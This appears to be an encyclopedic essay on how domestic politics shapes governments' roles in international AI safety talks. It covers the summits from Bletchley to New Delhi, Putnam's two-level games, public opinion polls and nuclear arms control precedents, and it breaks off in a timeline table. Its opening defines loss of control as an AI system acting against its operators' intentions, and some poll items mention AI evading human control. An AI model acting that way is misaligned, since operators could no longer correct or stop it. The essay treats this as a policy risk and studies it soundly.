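# Domestic politics and governments' participation in international AI safety talks

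## The talks so far, and how politics at home can affect them

International AI safety talks are bilateral or multilateral meetings where governments discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, whether or not they agree to anything binding. Most concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Delegates discuss misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, and loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.

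International AI safety talks became regular in 2023, the year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Governments' positions in them have shifted. Britain convened the first summit in November 2023 and fifteen months later refused to sign the third summit's statement. Elections, parliaments, companies and leaders' ambitions may explain such shifts, but so may pressure from abroad, and separating domestic from foreign causes takes some care.

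### The main talks since 2023

| Date | Place and host | Participants | Form of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, Britain | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Non-binding declaration |
| May 2024 | Seoul, South Korea (with Britain) | Governments and AI companies | Non-binding statements, voluntary company pledges |
| May 2024 | Geneva | US and Chinese officials | Exchange of views, no joint text |
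| February 2025 | Paris, France | Governments and AI companies | Non-binding statement, without US and British signatures |
| From 2025 | United Nations | Experts on a scientific panel; governments in a Global Dialogue | Scientific assessments and discussion |
| February 2026 | New Delhi, India | Governments and AI companies | Non-binding declaration |
| 2026 | US–China meetings | The two governments | Bilateral contacts, no treaty |

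The UK government (2023) announced the Bletchley Declaration on the summit's opening day as a "world-first agreement". According to Computer Weekly, the signatories included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia as well as the rich democracies, and South Korea and France were to host the next two summits. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, the journalist Kraus (2025) describes a shift in focus from risk to economic opportunity between the Seoul and Paris summits. He finds the same shift in the G7 group of large democracies, whose 2023 code of conduct for AI developers covered tests for self-replicating models but whose 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety".

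### Why the form of the result matters

Almost nothing in the table is binding. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, affirms that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", but sets no limit that a court or an inspector could apply. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) observe in *Governing dual-use technologies* that international coordination on AI had until then focused on defining risks and setting voluntary standards. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that many researchers criticize existing initiatives for relying on voluntary commitments and broad principles. Exceptions include the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, which is a treaty. Kraus notes that the United States signed it after seeking exemptions for private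 companies.

No legislature has to vote on a declaration. A British minister informed MPs of the Bletchley results in a written statement, published on the UK Parliament website, that required no decision from them. An American president needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate to make a treaty, but can have a delegate endorse a summit communiqué without a Senate vote.

Domestic opponents therefore have to use other means, one of which is funding. Several governments set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test frontier models, and an institute can do only the testing it has funding for. (Britain put £100 million into the task force that became its institute.) Hearings and public criticism can also make it embarrassing for a government to keep participating. Most importantly, a new government can drop its predecessor's commitments without having them repealed.

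The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 shows how this last channel operates even when the obligations are detailed. President Obama never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty. As Wasil and colleagues recount, the Trump administration left it in 2018, objecting that it did too little about Iran's nuclear programme and nothing about its missiles. International inspectors confirmed that Iran kept complying at first, but it reduced its compliance as American sanctions began to hurt. Governments can enter and leave informal undertakings easily because no majority has to approve them.

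### Two-level games and win-sets

The standard account of how diplomacy and domestic politics interact is *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, by the American political scientist Robert Putnam (1988). It describes negotiation as a two-level game in which a leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with parties, ministries and interest groups at another. A move that makes sense at one table may be ruinous at the other.

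Putnam's main case is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to spend more, Japan to aim for faster growth, and the United States to lift controls on domestic oil prices. In each country, a minority inside the government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but could not get it through alone. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus but pretended to be reluctant. Putnam concludes that these changes required both foreign pressure and allies inside each government.

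Putnam's central concept is the win-set, the set of all agreements that a government could get accepted at home. A deal is possible only where the parties' win-sets overlap. Acceptance can be a formal vote, such as the Senate's on a treaty, but Putnam includes any domestic process that an agreement needs to take effect. A trade union that refuses to cooperate with an austerity programme, for example, has in effect voted it down. This wide definition makes the theory usable for AI talks, where formal votes are rare.

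As a hypothetical example, every possible agreement on frontier AI could be rated for strictness from 0 to 10. At 0, governments promise nothing. At 2, they publish a statement of shared concern. At 6, they require companies to give full safety test results to the other side, and at 10, they let foreign inspectors veto the training of any large model. Government A, whose public is worried about AI, can get anything from 4 to 9 accepted at home. Below 4, its critics would call the deal a sham, and above 9, its own companies would strongly oppose it. Government B, which has a large AI industry, can get anything from 1 to 6 accepted.

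| Stage | A can accept | B can accept | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 to 9 | 1 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| B comes to depend on a small party that opposes handing over full results | 4 to 9 | 1 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| B's companies campaign against any strict testing duty | 4 to 9 | 1 to 3 | None |

In the middle row, B's government has become weaker at home, which strengthens its bargaining position abroad. Its negotiators can truthfully say that 6 would never pass, and A has to settle for something looser. If B's government weakens further at home, there is no agreement left to sign, even though neither leader has changed his or her mind about AI. As Putnam points out, the expectation of defeat at home can end negotiations before anybody votes.

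Public alarm about AI in A could produce the same deadlock if A's voters insisted on at least 7 while B stayed at 6. But A's lower limit is the less realistic part of the example, since governments seldom fall because a declaration was too weak. A text at 2 arouses little opposition anywhere, which is probably part of why the United States and China could both endorse the Bletchley Declaration.

A win-set grows when the people whose consent matters have more to lose from the absence of an agreement, so a serious AI accident might widen B's win-set even if its companies kept up their campaign. Politicisation often shrinks a win-set, because moving an issue from specialists to the general public can bring in groups who worry less about the talks collapsing. Putnam gives this as a reason why diplomats value secrecy.

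Division at home can also help a negotiator by widening the range of agreements that voters would accept. Putnam imagines voters choosing between agreement X, agreement Y and no agreement. Of these voters, 45 percent want X and would rather have nothing than Y, another 45 percent want Y and would rather have nothing than X, and the remaining 10 percent prefer Y but would take X over nothing. Either agreement would win a yes-or-no vote with 55 percent. If the country were more united, with 90 percent holding the first view, only X could pass.

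A government may also break an agreement, either because it gains by cheating or because it signed in good faith and could not deliver. Putnam calls the second case involuntary defection, and fear of it can prevent a deal just as distrust of motives can. A foreign ministry that expects the other side's next election to undo an AI agreement has reason to concede little now.

### Audience costs, salience and the record of democracies

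Putnam's theory concerns what a government can get accepted. A further question is whether voters punish a leader who makes a public commitment and then abandons it. Political scientists call this price an audience cost. The term became common through Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, a mathematical model of two states in a crisis. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and backing down costs more the longer the public confrontation has lasted. A leader who keeps escalating thus gives the opponent some evidence of resolve. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to retreat, and Fearon infers that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states. (Whether leaders who face no competitive elections also pay such costs is a matter of dispute.)

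If the mechanism carried over to AI, a democratic leader's public promise to stop a dangerous practice would be more credible than an autocrat's, but the historical evidence is discouraging. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) examined crises since 1945, focusing on Suez, the Cuban missile crisis, the Sino-Indian War and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any audience costs in the strict sense. Leaders kept their threats vague to leave themselves a way out. Publics cared far more about whether the policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said earlier. In the few cases where such costs appeared, the public had wanted a hard line before anyone issued a threat.

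Both findings bear on AI diplomacy, even though a promise to cooperate differs from a threat of war. Summit statements are so vague that a leader can gradually abandon one without visibly breaking it, and voters who care little about the subject will not notice.

The salience of an issue is how much it affects the way people vote, which can be very different from what they say when asked about it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 75 percent of voters tell a pollster they favour strict international rules on AI, but only 1 percent would change their vote over it. Another 3 percent work in firms that expect to lose from the rules, and all of them would change theirs. A leader who reads only the poll will miss that the rules could lose more votes than they gain. Putnam makes a related point that trade negotiations cause more domestic conflict than monetary ones because more people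 stay out of disputes over monetary policy.

Despite these frictions, democracies have been more likely than autocracies to conclude agreements in at least one field, trade. *Why Democracies Cooperate More* (Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff, 2002) found that, since the Second World War, democratic countries had been about twice as likely as autocratic ones to form a preferential trade agreement, and pairs of democracies roughly four times as likely as pairs of autocracies.

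Their explanation depends on what voters can see. A leader sets tariffs, often higher than the typical voter would like, because protected industries reward the leader for them. World prices then shift for reasons nobody at home controls. Voters see the resulting prices in the shops but cannot tell how much of the damage the leader caused, so they may vote out a leader who did nothing wrong. A trade agreement helps such a leader by publicly committing the government to lower barriers. If the government cheats, foreign partners or a body such as the World Trade Organization will complain loudly enough for voters to hear. Leaders whose jobs depend on elections gain most from being able to reassure voters in this way.

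Mansfield and colleagues tested only trade, so it is unclear how far their findings carry over to AI. The mechanism needs at least two things that AI talks so far lack. The first is a public warning when a government breaks an agreement. No organisation publishes findings that a country has breached the Bletchley Declaration, and the text is too general for anyone to do so. The second is voters who feel the consequences of bad policy as directly as shoppers feel a price. Researchers on trade also disagree. Dai (2002), in *Political Regimes and International Trade*, disputed an earlier paper by Mansfield and the same two colleagues, arguing that whether two democracies agree on lower trade barriers than a democracy and an autocracy would depends on what their decision-makers want.

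Mansfield and colleagues' finding that democracies reach trade agreements more readily is also in some tension with Putnam's account of two-level games. In that account, rulers free of domestic pressure have larger win-sets and should find agreement easier, though they bargain from a weaker position because they cannot argue that parliament would object. Both can be right, because an autocrat may be able to accept almost any deal but see little reason to want one. The retreat on AI that Kraus documents in 2025 took place among democracies, which is a reason for caution in generalizing from the trade result.

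### Five domestic routes

Elections are the most obvious way for domestic politics to affect the talks. A leader who expects to win or lose votes over AI will adjust the country's position before the election. This requires voters to care enough about AI for it to affect their vote. If it were happening, candidates would campaign on the issue and governments would change their positions as elections approached.

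Opposition parties and legislatures can act even when voters are not paying attention. Legislatures control spending, can summon and question ministers, and can refuse to pass the laws needed to carry out a promise. An opposition party that expects to win power can also announce that it will abandon an agreement, which immediately makes the agreement less valuable to other countries. Putnam adds that party discipline gives a leader a larger "win-set", meaning a wider range of agreements that could win approval at home.

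Organised interests include companies, trade unions, professional bodies and campaign groups. They have most influence when an agreement would burden a few of them heavily and everyone else lightly. Rules for frontier AI largely fit this description because only a handful of firms build it. The ban on biological weapons offers a precedent. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed method of checking compliance with it because the method might expose proprietary information. Inspections of AI laboratories would raise the same objection.

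A leader's wish for standing can bring a government to the table even when no group at home has asked for talks. Putnam remarks that appearing on the world stage gives heads of government an advantage over their domestic opponents, and that Western summits had come to favour publicity over substance. Hosting an AI summit offers this benefit at little risk. Putnam also observes, in a footnote, that leaders sometimes gain at home by loudly rejecting a deal. This could help explain why a government would refuse to sign an AI text that contains no obligations, since avoiding obligations is unlikely to be the reason.

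The last route is a regime's concern for its own survival. It matters most in party-states such as China, where one party controls the government and there are no competitive national elections. Rulers there may fear that AI will cause unrest or spread information they cannot control, and they may equally fear the economic consequences of falling behind. These fears could push them towards talks or away from them. Rulers in such systems still need domestic consent, but from different people. In 1930, as Putnam mentions, Japan's constitution as then interpreted gave the military a special role in accepting a naval treaty.

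### Rival explanations, and how to test them

Rivalry between states, for example, can change a government's position on AI talks without any of these routes playing a part. A country may refuse limits because it fears losing its lead, or seek them because it fears its rival's systems. Kraus cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that in 2025 the United States held roughly 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 percent. Other democracies may have concluded that caution would leave them still further behind.

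New AI capabilities could also explain why governments joined the talks. In the months after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI released a stronger model, a prominent open letter called for a pause in training even more powerful ones, and OpenAI's chief executive testified before the US Congress. Governments might have met at Bletchley in November 2023 regardless of what their voters thought.

Commercial interest is another explanation. States want investment, tax revenue and companies of their own, and the Paris summit closed with investment pledges in the hundreds of billions. This explanation is hard to distinguish from the route through organised interests. Ministers might drop safety language because they believe AI will make the country richer, or because a company with friends in the cabinet asked them to. Only the second is domestic politics in the sense used here, but the public statement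 will probably read the same in both cases.

Three kinds of evidence can help to separate the explanations. Timing is the easiest to obtain, and it can rule out a supposed cause that came after its effect. Kraus applies this test to France, which in late 2023 joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose AI models that France itself had proposed eighteen months earlier. Donald Trump won his second term a year after France's reversal, so his election cannot have caused it. Often, though, possible causes occur too close together for timing to separate them. In January 2025 Trump took office and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that shook American confidence and wiped a record sum off the chipmaker Nvidia's market value. The Paris summit opened the following month. The change of government could explain a harder American line there, but so could alarm about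 China.

Insiders' accounts can show what ministers and officials were worrying about when they decided, but they need careful handling. Schmidt's public reluctance in 1978 would have misled anyone who relied on his speeches, and even private accounts conflict. Putnam quotes an official of Japan's finance ministry who attributed his government's decision that year 70 percent to foreign pressure and 30 percent to internal politics. An official at the trade ministry, which had been on the winning side, guessed that it was half and half.

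The effect of domestic politics is easiest to see when governments in similar international positions make different choices. Rivalry with China and the release of a new AI model affect all of America's European allies at about the same time, so neither can easily explain why one signs a statement and another does not. In Paris, France signed and Britain refused, though both are medium-sized nuclear powers and American allies with AI companies to protect. Their positions were not identical, because France was the host and could hardly refuse its own text, and Britain had left the EU, whose AI rules bind France.

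## Surveys: what voters say about international AI rules

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want rules for advanced AI. Smaller majorities want their government to work on such rules with other countries, and support can drop below half when a question mentions a pause in development. Fewer surveys cover Britain, Germany, India and China. They also find strong support for regulation, but opinion varies by country on whether it should be national or international. There is much less evidence that voters anywhere rank AI among their main concerns.

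### What Americans say they want

In March and April 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78 percent rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48 percent gave it a 10. Almost as many, 72 percent, gave a rating of 6 or more to the importance of the United States leading the world in AI, and the same share rated their concern about China leading at 6 or more.

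RAND then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Of the people who named an institution, more than half chose one of the two partnerships.

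Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. It could equally express distrust of everyone on the list, and people who distrust every existing institution would be hard to win over to a new international one. The words "manage and operate" are also a problem, because running an AI system is different from regulating the companies that run one. Someone might support a group of friendly countries sharing an AI laboratory, as European states share the physics laboratory CERN, and still object to foreign inspectors at an American company. The answers suggest that many Americans are open to foreign partners, but they are weak evidence of support for a treaty.

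Sargent and colleagues also used RAND's data to estimate how the odds of choosing each institution over "none of the above" changed with people's other answers. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14 percent and private firms by about 11 percent. It made no detectable difference to the odds of choosing a multinational partnership, but each extra point given to the importance of monitoring raised those odds by about 23 percent. Fear of China therefore seems to increase support for American institutions more than it reduces support for international ones.

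*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, found a wider gap between support for rules in general and support for international rules. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78 percent chose the standards and 8 percent no regulation. Only 55 percent supported coordinating with allies on standards, and 26 percent were opposed.

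Part of this gap comes from the format of the questions. The 78 percent had to pick one of two positions, and the other left companies with no duties. The coordination figure measures support for a single proposal, which people can reject without endorsing anything else. Three domestic proposals in the same poll also used the single-proposal format, and their support ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing of the most capable models to 71 percent for mandatory safety testing before release. Support for international coordination is 4 to 16 points lower than support for these proposals, instead of 23.

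The content of the questions probably explains the rest of the gap. The question on standards named concrete dangers, including biological weapons and AI that evades human control, while coordination with allies is only a means of dealing with them. A voter who wants companies to test their models may doubt that foreign governments would help. Partisanship explains little, since the gap was nearly the same in both parties. Among Democrats, 82 percent supported standards and 55 percent supported coordination, compared with 77 and 49 percent among Republicans.

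The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy body that favours regulating AI. It recruited its respondents from opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys, so the usual margin of error (here 4.2 points) understates the uncertainty. But the institute reports that the polling company YouGov repeated a set of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers.

Gallup also found a preference for partners in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on American technological competitiveness. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 42 percent of adults wanted the United States to advance AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent with a few of its closest allies, and 14 percent alone. Democrats were almost twice as likely as Republicans to want the broad coalition (58 against 30 percent),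 though only 19 percent of Republicans wanted the country to act alone. But Gallup asked how the country should develop AI, so someone who hopes to beat China with allies' help would give the same answer as someone who hopes for shared limits.

Gallup also found that 80 percent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, while only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development. Yet 79 percent of the same sample thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

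The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026, shows more clearly how strongly people hold that last view. In the survey, 43 percent said it was extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI, and another 34 percent said it was somewhat important. The total, 77 percent, is close to Gallup's figure, but nearly half of that majority said only "somewhat important". Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say extremely or very important (54 percent against 34 percent), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to say so as those under 30.

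Pew also asked which country was ahead. China was named by 36 percent and the United States by 12 percent, while 18 percent thought the two were about equal and a third were unsure. Voters who believe China already leads may find it odd to be warned that strict rules would give China the lead.

### How the wording changes the answer

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a ban on local data centres depended on the alternative offered. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban. When it was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety and security standards, 38 percent chose an identically worded ban and 47 percent chose the regulated data centre. This difference could arise without anyone changing their mind about data centres. An international AI agreement would presumably also get more support when the alternative is no rules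 than when it is a good set of national rules.

Three other surveys help show how voters respond when a question mentions a treaty, a pause or a partner that might cheat. For *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults briefings and arguments from both sides before asking for their views in July and August 2025. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September 2026, and the conservative outlet The Blaze reported the results in *Poll* (2026). The conservative polling project America's New Majority Project asked about China's trustworthiness some time between late 2022 and mid-2024.

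| What the question offered | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with allies on AI standards | 55 percent for, 26 percent against | AI Policy Institute |
| A treaty banning weapons that fire without human control, with an agency to enforce it | 74 percent for | Program for Public Consultation |
| Pausing AI development to reduce its risks | 48 percent for, 31 percent against | The Blaze |
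| Limits on rapid AI development in the US | 66 percent for, falling to 50 percent after a reminder that China might lead | America's New Majority Project |
| Trusting the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI | 74 percent do not | America's New Majority Project |

The treaty drew more support than coordination with allies, although a treaty with an enforcement agency would bind the United States far more tightly. Its subject probably raised support, because weapons that choose their own targets are easier to picture and to dislike than frontier models in general. Respondents had also heard arguments against the treaty, including that the ban could give an advantage to enemies who ignored it, and between 60 and 64 percent found them convincing. More found the supporting arguments convincing, and in the end the two parties' voters supported the treaty at almost the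 same rate. Support had been higher in March 2024, at 81 percent.

The pause was the least popular proposal, and support for it differed by party. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58 percent wanted a pause and 28 percent did not, while Trump voters split 44 to 40. In the same poll, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were divided over whether slowing down was acceptable if the country might fall behind as a result.

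The polling firm Change Research got a firmer answer in April 2026, when it asked 2,702 registered voters to choose in a similar trade-off. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead in AI as a result. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, though the margin was smaller than among Democrats. Change Research had found a similar majority in March 2025, when most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

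It is unclear why Change Research found a majority where Politico found a split. Respondents may have heard "stricter rules" as a burden on technology companies and "slowing down" as a sacrifice by the whole country. The two firms also polled different populations five months apart, which may explain part of the difference.

America's New Majority Project asked the same people the same question before and after reminding them about China, which makes for a cleaner comparison. Support for developing AI as fast as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent after the reminder, but limits remained more popular. A much older experiment, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, also suggests that arguments about China have limited effects. Respondents saw several messages about an arms race between the two countries, and all but one did little to change their views. The exception produced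 a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

Most Republicans and Democrats doubt that China would comply with limits on AI. In the America's New Majority Project survey, 82 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep its word on AI limits, and only 4 percent of Americans trusted it a great deal. That survey predates the US–China AI meetings of 2026, but newer research is consistent with it. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li 2026) used parallel surveys in the United States and China to measure whom people trusted to govern AI. In both countries, people trusted their own government most and the rival government least. Those who thought AI was beneficial and supported international cooperation had more trust in everyone, including the rival government.

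American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, surveyed 1,000 Americans in May 2026 and found that 70 percent believed the Chinese Communist Party controls both private firms and the military. This belief could work against an agreement, because it makes any Chinese company look like part of a rival state, or in favor of one, because it implies that Beijing could make its AI developers obey a deal if it wanted to.

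Voters who distrust a country may still support talks with it. In July 2025, a majority of Americans favoured cooperation and engagement with Beijing in general, although Republicans remained focused on limiting China's rise (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2025). People may want their government to negotiate with a country they expect to cheat, provided that someone checks compliance. The Maryland question included an enforcement agency, which may be one reason the proposal received so much support.

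### Experiments in Britain, Germany, India and China

Two large experiments each measured opinions about AI rules in several countries. Both used a conjoint design, in which respondents choose between two invented proposals whose features the researchers vary at random. If proposals with a certain feature win more often than those without it, the feature itself must be attracting support.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Britain, Germany, India, China, the United States, Brazil and South Africa. Respondents chose between proposals that aimed at either innovation or safety, came from governments or firms, and applied nationally or internationally. They chose safety proposals about 56 percent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 percent, a difference of 12 percentage points. International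 proposals beat national ones by only about 3 points.

| Country | Safety or innovation? | International or national? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Safety, strongly | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | International |
| China | No statistically significant preference | National |
| United States | Safety, strongly | No clear preference |

The public is thus least supportive of international rules in the two countries whose agreement would matter most. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this pattern to trade and environmental politics, where people's views tend to follow their country's competitive position. The Chinese result also calls for some caution, because people in a party-state may be reluctant to tell a survey company that their government should share its authority.

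The apparent contradiction between the U.S. finding and the majorities for working with allies may come from the questions asked. Neither Gallup nor the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to compare an international rule with an otherwise identical national one. Americans may approve of coordination when someone suggests it and still not prefer it to a law passed by Congress.

When respondents rated the proposals one at a time, even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the scale. Voters in these countries would apparently tolerate either national or international rules. In Putnam's terms, public opinion leaves governments a large win-set.

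The experiment's proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not frontier AI as such. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, which fits the high support for a treaty on autonomous weapons in Maryland's survey. This suggests that people want other countries involved when a danger obviously crosses borders. They might think of loss of control in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

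In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv asked about global agreements, which brought their survey closer to the subject of the summits. Between June and August 2024 they surveyed 45,135 people in Britain, Germany, India, China, Japan and the United States. The hypothetical agreements varied in how many countries joined (from 40 to 160), who led the drafting, how strong the enforcement was and which risks were covered. Respondents preferred broad membership, some form of enforcement and United Nations leadership, which was popular in all six countries. The effects were moderate. Whichever feature varied, an agreement's chance of being chosen generally stayed between about 40 and 55 percent.

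The talks that governments have held fall short of these preferences. The Bletchley Declaration had fewer signatories than the smallest agreement in the experiment, and it had no enforcement. A government that sought a broader and stricter agreement would probably gain some public approval, but the effects are small enough that it has little reason to fear voters' reaction if it settles for less.

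### From majority support to pressure on governments

Lundgren and Tallberg's own comparison of opinion with policy counts against inferring from these majorities that governments are under pressure to negotiate. They describe the American approach as centred on innovation, market-led governance and national flexibility, and find that it matches public preferences worst of all the approaches they examine, even among American respondents. If majorities reliably changed government policy, this mismatch should not have lasted.

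One reason it can last is that voters give AI low priority. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Citing earlier political research, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues the public cares little about. They are campaigners who want a new style of campaign on AI risk, so they have some interest in showing that the old style failed. But their finding that voters give AI low priority is consistent with earlier surveys.

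Voters who care about the issue must still be able to tell which party to reward. The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel on 24–28 September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly. Twenty-three percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job.

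The AI Policy Institute's report calls partisan differences "negligible" and seems to treat this agreement between the parties' voters as a strength. The agreement may also weaken the incentive to campaign on the issue, because a party has little to gain from promoting something its opponents' supporters also want unless the opposing politicians resist it. But the 39 percent who trust neither party could be an opportunity for whichever party makes AI its issue.

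A leader also depends on some voters more than others, and the Republicans whose support President Trump most needed were closer to his position on AI than the country as a whole. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 67 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. He had resisted calls to slow down, arguing that China would gain an advantage. Among Republicans, 54 percent thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 76 percent of Democrats, and Republicans attached more importance to competing with China.

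Broad support that few people act on can leave a leader free to join talks or avoid them. About a quarter of likely American voters oppose coordinating AI standards with allies, but there is no reason to think they care more about the subject than the majority does. A president would probably lose few votes by either signing a modest agreement or walking away from it. Gallego and colleagues similarly think that public opinion may matter less than other factors but could constrain governments in some cases, particularly where nationalism and distrust are growing.

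The main reply is that people can hold latent opinions for years without voting on them, until an event makes them act. If so, a prudent leader would respond to the anger an accident could cause, and polls about today's priorities would understate the pressure on leaders. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear energy, where research has found that public preferences react strongly to major events. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74 percent expected AI to become a more important political issue.

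Some evidence suggests that AI can attract sudden attention. Trippenbach and colleagues report that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the launch of ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit, then rose in late August 2025 after press reports linked chatbots to suicides. A year later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 percent favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. But searching for a topic or telling a pollster about a worry takes far less commitment than changing one's vote.

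Voters who do become active may also ask for something other than international talks. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, messages about risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. In AP-NORC's poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. Data centres had also become a prominent issue in several major American races. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21 percent favoured them. Governments can respond to most of these complaints with domestic laws or planning decisions.

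A serious accident in which people lost control of an AI system would be harder to handle through domestic policy alone, but much of the public's response would depend on whose system caused it. If the system were Chinese, voters who distrust Beijing might demand tougher restrictions on China before calling for an agreement. Among Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72 percent already supported controls on exporting AI software and hardware to adversaries, and 49 percent supported coordinating standards with allies.

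## Nuclear arms control: when public pressure moved governments to negotiate

Nuclear arms control is the best-documented case of voters pressing governments to negotiate about a dangerous technology. Americans campaigned against nuclear tests in the 1950s and early 1960s, and for a halt to the arms race in the early 1980s. Talks followed both times, but scholars still disagree about how much the campaigns helped bring them about. When a treaty went to the US Senate for approval, a few senators who specialised in defence had more influence than ordinary voters.

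### Fallout and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

Atmospheric nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout over long distances, and some of it ended up in milk. Parents could worry about that without knowing anything about nuclear strategy. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018) describes how the resulting protests affected policy. President Eisenhower was open to arms control but had little interest in halting tests. He preferred his own proposals, such as "Atoms for Peace", a plan to share civilian nuclear technology. Protest in the United States and abroad convinced his administration that arms talks would have to put testing first.

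According to Knopf, protesters had little influence on the terms once serious negotiations began, though they could help again at the end by lobbying senators to approve a treaty. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 fits this account. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, so it dealt with most of the fallout and let both sides keep developing weapons. People worried about one visible harm may be satisfied when it stops, even if the larger danger remains.

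Protest better explains why nuclear testing was on the agenda than why the United States and the Soviet Union reached an agreement in 1963. Eisenhower left office without a treaty, and Kennedy signed one less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis had given Kennedy and Khrushchev reasons apart from protest to want an agreement.

*Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998) tested the argument more broadly with a statistical analysis of when the United States was willing to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War. It found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of those decisions. A single country makes few such decisions in four decades, so the result depends partly on the accompanying case studies. It also concerns only the willingness to negotiate, which does not guarantee an agreement.

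### The nuclear freeze and Reagan's turn to negotiation

In 1979 several American peace groups were asking the United States to stop making nuclear weapons regardless of what the Soviet Union did. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, urged them to ask both countries to stop. She told them that "the great majority" of Americans would then agree. Her proposal, the nuclear freeze, was for a US–Soviet agreement to end the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons.

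The historian Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, describes how the freeze campaign's organisers carefully aimed at the political mainstream. They turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and put their headquarters in St. Louis. They began with town meetings, city councils and churches, and planned to enter electoral politics only later. By mid-1982 the campaign was active in three quarters of congressional districts. It delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions at the United Nations, and 25 national trade unions eventually backed it. Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72 percent of Americans in favour of a freeze and 20 percent against.

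| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1980 | Voters in 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts approve a freeze |
| March 1982 | Senators Kennedy and Hatfield announce a freeze resolution; 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings back a freeze |
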